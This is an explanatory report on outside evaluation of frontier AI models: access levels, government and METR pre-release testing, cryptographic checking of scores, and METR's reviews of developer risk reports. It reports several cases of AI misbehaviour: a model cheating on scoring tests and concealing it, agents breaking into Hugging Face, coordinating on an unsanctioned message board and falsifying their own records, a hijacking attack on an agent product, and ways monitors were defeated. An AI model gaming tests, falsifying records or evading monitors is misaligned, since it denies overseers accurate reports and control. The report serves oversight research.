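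Charnock and colleagues published a separate scale of three access levels (ALs) in the same month. It covers only tests for dangerous capabilities. It describes what the developer gives the evaluator but does not grade what the evaluator can conclude.

AL1 is black-box access, including helpful-only versions, checkpoints and raw reasoning, plus basic information about the model. AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. AL3 adds white-box access, a breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports with transcripts. The suggested uses range from minor updates at AL1 to models with a step change in capabilities at AL3. Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a model with private weights. AAL-3 requires white-box access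 for every model, which is another reason it was not achievable.

The abbreviations are easy to confuse, and the two scales don't line up. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model would still learn too little about the company's decisions for an audit at AAL-3. The scales also define black-box access differently. Brundage and colleagues include the scores from which a model calculates its word probabilities in their black-box AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues treat those scores as grey-box access.

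On Charnock and colleagues' scale, evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and more at AL3. AL1 is supposed to be the minimum, but two of the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had less than a week. In that time, an evaluator can run its existing tests, but may not be able to build a better one if a test breaks or the model does something odd.

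### Testing before release

Private evaluators have tested some models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, hacking and planning biological laboratory work. It gave evaluators early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and some of its own results, and let several groups read the model's raw reasoning. Early checkpoints give evaluators more time, but the developer may change the model before launch, so the results may not apply to the released version.

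Outside checkers need an invitation from the developer to test a model privately before release. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could test those models without the companies' involvement because the weights were free to download.

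Unlike most private evaluators, governments can test models in classified settings and draw on specialists who know things about weapons and hacking that they can't share with a company. The US government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none.

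A July 2025 CAISI test is a good argument for longer access, because CAISI would have missed a working attack if it had stopped after its first analysis. It found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It later combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that the company fixed the problem within one business day.

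AISI worked with OpenAI in a similar way from May to August 2025, looking for ways round the safeguards against biological misuse. According to the account on OpenAI's website, OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, prototype safeguards, internal policy guidance and the raw reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of testing. Work like this makes a product safer but does not give the public an independent check on a published claim.

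Developers give governments access voluntarily, and in 2026 that access proved fragile. An executive order that President Trump signed in June asks developers to give the US government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before releasing them to trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The administration finalised its testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process productive, but outsiders cannot tell what Astra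 had to pass without seeing the framework.

Britain's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving AISI access. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had it. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked both companies to hold back new models, including Claude Opus 5.5, from AISI until US officials had tested them. METR, a private American non-profit, published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 on September 22, the day the model launched, so it seems to have had access that the British government lacked.

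The British government said on October 12 that AISI would keep its early access after all. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent.

Outside testing may become more common. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research warns that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about how a model behaves outside the test settings. As NPR describes it, the pledge would cover almost anything from a week of prompting to an audit at AAL-2.

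### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had fairly deep access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but still could not get a reliable measurement. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, instructions for OpenAI's own scaffold, and answers to questions about risks inside the company. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication.

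METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon on a set of software tasks, and it has an estimate of how long each task would take a skilled person. A 50% time horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take such a person ten hours.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret marking tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts, and METR (2026) reported all three possibilities:

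| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None reported, because the figure is far beyond the range the tasks can measure |

An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 30% of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the four cheating attempts are excluded, it succeeds on three of six, so its horizon is 20 hours, but that estimate uses fewer tasks.

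None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats may have been unable to solve the task, or cheating may have been quicker. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

To solve this problem, METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat on, and more long ones, rather than more access to Sol. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. This seems reasonable, but METR had to base it on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared.

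METR did lack the access to tell whether a future model with a cleaner record than Sol's was better behaved or just better at hiding misbehaviour. It thought an ordinary pre-release test could never settle this, because the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR had seen Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and found it somewhat reassuring that this was so visible. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these faults, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR also gave OpenAI credit for not training Sol against its chain of thought. The access METR lists does not include training logs, so it presumably took OpenAI's word for that.

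### Why developers hold back

Developers have good reasons to limit access, most clearly to the weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards, and the developer could never get them back. Even without the weights, outsiders who can read a model's word probabilities can work out parts of its design, including the size of some internal layers. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

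Giving an evaluator access also takes up the time of engineers who know the system, usually just before a launch, when they have least to spare. If the developer keeps improving the model during a 20-day test, the results may be for a version that nobody will use.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage most of the security risk with familiar precautions, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, background checks and logs of everything an evaluator opens. Much of their evidence comes from other industries, where a leak is usually less dangerous. Stolen bank records harm the bank and its customers, but stolen model weights could help people attack anyone. This is a strong reason to keep weights on the developer's own servers, and evaluators can still do a lot with them there through a controlled interface. The security case for withholding approval records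 or test transcripts is much weaker, since an evaluator can read them on the developer's premises.

### Checking a claim without handing over secrets

The simplest method is a secure room at the developer's office, where the evaluator reads the documents on a company computer, with an escort and without bringing any wireless devices. The cost is mostly travel and staff time. The evaluator can check what the documents say, but has to trust that the company has provided all the relevant ones.

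For test scores, a chip can do part of the work. Some processors have a secure enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran. Suppose a developer claims that its model scores 80%, and an evaluator wants to check this with 500 secret tasks. The developer doesn't want to reveal the weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal the tasks. The check could go like this:

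1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single digit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
2. The two sides agree on a test program, including the scaffold, the settings, the number of attempts and the marking rules. They publish its hash and a hash of the tasks.
3. Each side sends its secret to the enclave in encrypted form. It releases the key only after the chip has attested that it is running the agreed program.
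4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the result, say 400 correct answers out of 500.
5. The chip signs a statement containing the result and the three hashes. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's public records.

The evaluator now knows that the model with that fingerprint scored 80% on those tasks under those rules, and neither side has seen the other's secret. This would also help ARC Prize keep its semi-private tasks secret.

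The extra computing should be affordable. AISI's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so even if the enclave doubled that, it would add little to the $300,000 or more that an AAL-1 audit costs. Engineering would cost more, because a large model runs on many chips, and each would need to attest and to encrypt its messages to the others. Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools need to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

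The attestation does not rule out several problems. Customers may be using a different model from the one tested, unless the developer attests to the customers' model as well. The developer may have tried 27 versions in private and submitted the best. The model may have underperformed on purpose. Someone may have tampered with the chip, which is why Brundage and colleagues' AAL-4 includes taking sample chips apart.

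Cheating is especially hard to detect if only the score leaves the enclave, because nobody can see what the model did. METR needed to see what Sol had done to know that some of its successes were not real. The two sides could agree to release the transcripts to the evaluator, but the developer would then give up some of the secrecy the enclave was meant to provide.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a checker doesn't have to trust the chip. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, runs the test, and produces a mathematical certificate that those weights gave those answers. Anyone can verify the certificate without learning the weights. But in the simplest version, the developer has to see the tasks, so the evaluator can't reuse them as a secret test.

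The main cost is computation, because the certificate has to cover the huge number of calculations behind every answer. If making the certificate took 1,000 times as much computing as the test, certifying a $168 run would cost $168,000. Sampling can reduce this cost. The developer first commits to all 500 answers, so that it can't change them later, and the evaluator then picks 50 at random for the developer to prove. A developer that wanted to turn a true score of 75% into 80% would have to fake 25 answers, and the evaluator would have about a 7% chance of missing all of them. With 100 proofs, that chance falls to about 0.3%, at a fifth of the cost of proving all 500 answers.

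These techniques suit test scores much better than claims about people. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered an approval record since it was entered, but not that the approval meeting took place.

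## Outside review of a developer's written safety report

In much of a risk report, the developer describes evidence and argues that the evidence shows a risk is low. An outside reviewer can't rerun that argument like a benchmark or certify it with a chip, but can go through it claim by claim, ask for the records behind each claim, and compare the conclusion with what other people know about the model.

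METR, the non-profit that tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in this way. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had misreported the result of a staff survey. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but found that the survey would have been weak evidence for it even with the right count.

### Three tests for each claim

METR applies three tests to each major claim, as it explained in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025):

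- Adequacy of information: does the developer explain its evidence clearly, or would a little more disclosure clear up an ambiguity?
- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and does the developer's confidence match the strength of the evidence?
- Agreement with the claim: does METR think the claim has strong support, from the report or from anywhere else?

METR can agree with a badly argued claim because its agreement can rest on outside evidence. Suppose a developer wrote that its chatbot can't land a plane, and gave as evidence that the chatbot declined when one employee asked it to. The developer has stated its evidence clearly, but the reasoning is very weak. A reviewer who had watched the chatbot fail in a flight simulator could still agree with the claim.

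In its 2026 reviews, METR graded each report's information and rigour as sufficient or as having significant or critical issues. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change METR's view of the report's main conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough that METR disagrees with that conclusion.

### Two reviews of sabotage reports

The 2025 pilot covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and sample test data, and interviewed key employees. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on, though it could not publish the answers.

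Anthropic revised its report during the pilot, before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The revisions improved the report, but readers can't see most of the problems that Anthropic fixed. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the February 11 version, and a companion review covers a revision Anthropic sent on March 3. METR asked more than two dozen questions and checked all five redactions. METR thought publishing the redacted passages would disadvantage Anthropic without helping the public much, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them.

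METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two main objections. First, Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Second, Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities was a small staff survey, and METR doubted that the survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could hardly have hidden bad goals from its testers.

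Anthropic privately told METR that its own test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's score but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR also changed some of its grades in response to further information and revisions. It found significant issues of rigour in the February version's claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, but graded the same claim as sufficient in the March version.

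### Anthropic's argument about automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. One comes from automated research and development, or R&D. An AI system that could do nearly all the work of advancing a technical field might speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries. If it also had dangerous goals, it might cause a catastrophe itself. Anthropic rated this risk "very low". Simplified, the argument goes like this:

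1. Claude Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore far from able to automate AI research as a whole.
3. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

Anthropic could no longer support step 1 with automated tests. The model scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in another set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls the case for ruling out this ability "more tenuous than for any previous model". Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the staff survey.

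METR's review of this argument took nine weeks, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Anthropic gives a small METR team a non-public document with the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review and some monitoring results. The team can discuss it with Anthropic's staff on a shared Slack channel. |
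| March 25 | METR sends Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements. |
| April 14 | METR sends a draft review. |
| April 27 | METR sends two versions of the review, one of the existing report and one of the report as it expects Anthropic to revise it. |
| May 8 | METR publishes both versions. |

By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report's argument nor METR's review covered. METR also did not review the Risk Report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

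### From 16 answers to "none of the participants"

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", according to Anthropic. Three thought it was likely within that time, and two thought it was already possible.

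Anthropic then contacted the five who had given higher answers. It had reason to, because several had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic wrote in the system card that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

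| | Chance below 50% | Higher answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |

The 1 in the table comes from correspondence in which Anthropic told METR that one of the five participants had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Yet Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

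Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, Anthropic should have discarded the answer, leaving 15 people with known views and one without, but it counted the missing answer as a no. METR suggested a more accurate summary: after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50%, and one did not directly answer.

The Risk Report's summary of the survey also doesn't mention that five people first gave higher answers, so someone who hadn't read the system card would think the staff had been unanimous from the start. It leaves out the word "modest" too. Staff who doubt that modest improvements would be enough might give a different answer about a major engineering effort, so METR thought the omission slightly overstated the result.

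No outsider could have discovered the missing answer from the published documents. METR learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it, and METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. A less candid company could have left the same mistake uncorrected.

### Why 16 lowest answers would not have been enough

Correcting the count changes the result only slightly, from 16 out of 16 to 15 out of 16. The answer options were a bigger problem, because participants would choose the lowest one whether they put the chance of a replacement at 0.1% or 40%. Anthropic therefore can't tell from the survey whether participants considered a replacement a remote possibility or nearly as likely as not, and a larger sample would not have helped.

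A 40% chance of replacing junior researchers could still mean a much lower chance of catastrophe. If only one such case in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, the overall chance would be 0.04%, or one in 2,500. Anthropic could have argued this way, but it based its "very low" rating on the model's limited abilities. It also wrote that it had no agreed estimate of how likely the worst effects were, and called them at least plausible once AI could automate nearly all research in key fields. Without a low estimate for that later step, the rating depends on automation being unlikely, and the survey could not show that it was.

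METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. That would help, but the survey had other weaknesses:

- **Sample size.** Even if Anthropic had picked 16 people at random and all had said no, up to about 17% of its staff could have thought otherwise (at 95% confidence). METR considered this a minor issue.
- **Selective follow-up.** Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk. If a fifth of all participants had misread the question, about two of the 11 who answered "unlikely" would be among them, and nobody asked those 11 to reconsider. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the other five, but people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.
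- **Framing.** The survey's title and opening line told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level that calls for stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have nudged people towards a low estimate.
- **Calibration.** METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and these had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. It was especially doubtful about staff who had spent little time with a model estimating the most it could do.

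Anthropic deliberately included participants other than the heaviest users, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. This was a sensible way to avoid one bias, but it brought in people with less experience of the model. METR asked Anthropic to describe in future what access participants had and for how long.

### The rest of the argument

METR also found gaps in the steps that did not depend on the survey. Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research is an early indicator for other fields. METR thought it probably is, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between AI models and human experts in several sciences. METR did not investigate this deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

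A more serious gap was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Research could still speed up enormously, and bring the same dangers, if AI models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people decided what to study. Anthropic seems to accept the general point, because elsewhere in the same section it describes the threshold as the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams.

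Anthropic did have some evidence about acceleration. It estimated, with low confidence, that its models had improved at a fairly steady exponential rate for about a year. In the staff survey, the median participant thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. But Anthropic points out in its current policy that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress, and METR's doubts about self-reported productivity apply here too. Even so, an estimate that high is a good reason to address acceleration directly, which Anthropic did only briefly.

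### Why METR agreed anyway

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. It disputed Anthropic's inference, because it was uncertain whether the inability to automate research was enough, on its own, to consider the risk low.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of outside evidence. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private correspondence, which included further capability results and examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR said it still needed the outside evidence.

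Months of public use are a reasonable basis for judging whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but they come too late to inform the decision to release a model. They also can't help with a model that stays inside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later disclosed Model 2, an internal system it had no plans to ship. For a model like that, a reviewer would have to rely on private tests and the developer's own evidence, so flaws in the written argument would matter more.

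METR's grades can also mislead readers about the quality of Anthropic's argument, so they are best read with METR's comments. METR marked no issue as critical, but an issue counts as critical only if it makes METR disagree with the main conclusion, and outside evidence had already persuaded METR that the conclusion was right. Without that evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and, if the answers were not good enough, would have marked some issues as critical.

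### Reviewing the report before and after correction

METR published two reviews in May, as it had in March. The original review covers the Risk Report as it stood on April 27. The updated review assumes that Anthropic will make certain changes in response. There, METR removed its objections to the survey count and the missing word "modest", and so raised its grade for the report's information to sufficient. It kept its criticisms of the reasoning.

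This practice credits the developer for accepting a correction and preserves the criticism that prompted it. METR recommends that people read the original review, which is good advice because a company could otherwise fix a mistake quietly and point to a review that doesn't mention it. The weakness is that METR published its updated review before the public could see the corrections. In March, METR had at least received a revised document, but in May it relied on changes it expected Anthropic to make. If Anthropic never made them, the updated review would describe a report that doesn't exist. METR promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinions.

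It is unclear whether Anthropic changed the public text. On May 13, five days after publication, METR's page still described the revision as expected. The edition of the Risk Report dated February 2026 contains the disputed sentence, omits "modest" and has no change log at the front. Anthropic's log of safety policy updates, which it also uses to announce some related documents, has no entry for a revised Risk Report up to May 26. Anthropic may have posted a correction later or elsewhere, but the February edition gives readers no sign that the company accepted the criticism.

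Anthropic keeps much better records for its system cards. The change log for Opus 4.6 records a change in one test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another score fell from 53.1% to 53.0% after Anthropic improved its detection of cheating and found three more cases. A similar note would have been enough for the survey. The system card would have needed one too, because Anthropic had written there that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could become a replacement.

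### Who could stop a review, and who can ask for one

METR had signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic, so Anthropic checked the May reviews before they were published. According to METR, the main purpose was to let Anthropic remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR would have had the right to tell readers about any removals.

Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. This was a useful safeguard, though they would still not have known what METR had found. METR called the arrangement a pilot and said it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions. The dispute over evaluators' publication rights extends well beyond these two organisations.

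Unlike the sabotage report, the section on automated research had no redactions for METR to assess. But Anthropic had left most of the underlying evidence out of the report, including the survey questions and the internal tests, and METR did not consider whether those omissions were appropriate. Readers are less likely to notice omissions like these than blacked-out passages. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concerned AI agents inside four companies, states at the top whether redacted information mattered to the conclusions.

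On April 29, two days after METR sent its final versions, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must comply with such a request only because of its own voluntary policy, which it can amend.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust did not use this power for the next Risk Report, from August 2026. He thought the Trust should request a review next time at the latest. The Next Web noted that in the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. That increase would have been a good reason to seek a second opinion.

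### Advice before publication: gpt-oss

OpenAI asked METR for advice on its malicious fine-tuning experiments with gpt-oss before publishing the results. METR read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an older model. It then made 17 recommendations. METR described this work in October 2025.

METR's recommendations had to concern extra tests or ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and take no more than 14 business days to carry out. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model's weights. Within these limits, a reviewer can improve an experiment but can't object to what the company decides to do with the results.

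The advice improved the experiment. METR recommended more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in biology laboratory procedures. The test mattered because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. An early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI fixed it and tested all the models again, so the wrong scores did not appear in the final paper.

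OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's table lists only eight, probably because METR considered one of the nine only partly addressed. That recommendation asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model has "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers it potentially dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but did not share them. Even after the review, an outsider could check how OpenAI had run the experiments but not what result would have changed its conclusion.

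OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of the work. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it did make one material edit. Its discussion of the criteria for "High" capability had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it treats drafts as confidential. The public therefore can't see how OpenAI's text on this point changed during the review. The mistake in Anthropic's survey was published before METR criticized it, but anyone can compare the disputed sentence with METR's criticism.

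## Evaluators working inside the company

METR learned of the missing survey answer only because Anthropic mentioned it. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff, might find such an omission without being told. Four engagements in 2026 gave outsiders this kind of access, or something close to it, on very different terms. METR took part in all four. Each covered OpenAI, and one also covered three of its rivals.

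### One report on four companies

In May, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. All four use AI agents internally, and METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed how each company uses AI, so it can repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a new product. Regular assessments suit this risk because an agent could cause trouble inside a company long before its launch, and some internal models are never released.

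Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used it and how the company monitored it. METR also drew on the work of one of its researchers, who had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour.

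METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports a mixed result for that test. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thought current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, because a model does that sort of planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it.

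METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Some of the evidence consisted of statements by the companies. For example, they told METR that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR relied partly on the models' reasoning to judge whether monitoring would work, but its list of the material it received includes no training records that could confirm the companies' statement.

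The publication terms were better than those METR had accepted before. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. Eleven days earlier, METR had published its review of Anthropic's risk report under an agreement that gave Anthropic a veto.

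A company could withdraw from the exercise without public notice until it approved the use of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others started and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note.

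METR openly acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the overall assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

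Leaving out weak and marginal claims is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons between the companies hurts readers more. METR found that the monitoring systems varied in quality, and a customer or insurer would want to know which company's was worst. These choices give little reason to doubt METR's conclusion about the four companies together, but they make the report a poor basis for judging any one of them.

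### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 28, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. It agreed terms with OpenAI the next day, and three researchers started work that evening. Two were METR staff, and the third came from Redwood Research, under contract to METR.

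METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

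The agreement excluded several questions from METR's proposal. METR could not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. The scope also excluded agents' compromises of some of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

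#### How much of the record METR had

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice. The extra visits made a large difference to the evidence. Here, "transcript" means the record of one agent's actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 280 | Unknown. The full archive of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day. |
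| August 5–6 | About 285 | They held a minority of the activity in the attack. |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | They held a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board. |

METR checked how complete the transcripts were by taking 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and looking for each sender's transcript. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 concerned the attack, and METR found the sender of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. By the third visit, METR could trace 93 messages in a new sample of 100 to the exact action that sent them, and had probably identified the sender of six more.

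METR inferred that the agents in its final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the messages. With one failure in 100, the true figure could be as low as about 95%, so "well over" is slightly too strong, but the set was clearly close to complete.

This check is a good model for other evaluators. A company can mislead an evaluator by choosing which records to share, even if it alters none of them, and OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR used the message archive to find out how much was missing from the transcripts, which was possible only because OpenAI supplied both.

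If OpenAI had held to the original two days, METR would have published a report with few confident conclusions and missed one of its main findings. METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. It found such falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts.

METR's main conclusion was that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mostly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

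#### Using AI agents to read the evidence

To read every transcript in six days, each of the three researchers would have had to read more than 70 a day, and many were millions of words long. METR had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers spot-checked as best they could.

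In the analysis, one agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so METR worried that its summaries were too charitable.

A more awkward problem was that about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on Sol. METR noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out and was not confident it would have caught such a lie.

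Using a model from another developer would have removed this conflict, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided both problems, though with some loss of ability. Having a differently trained model review even a sample of the transcripts would have been useful, because it would be less likely to share Sol's biases.

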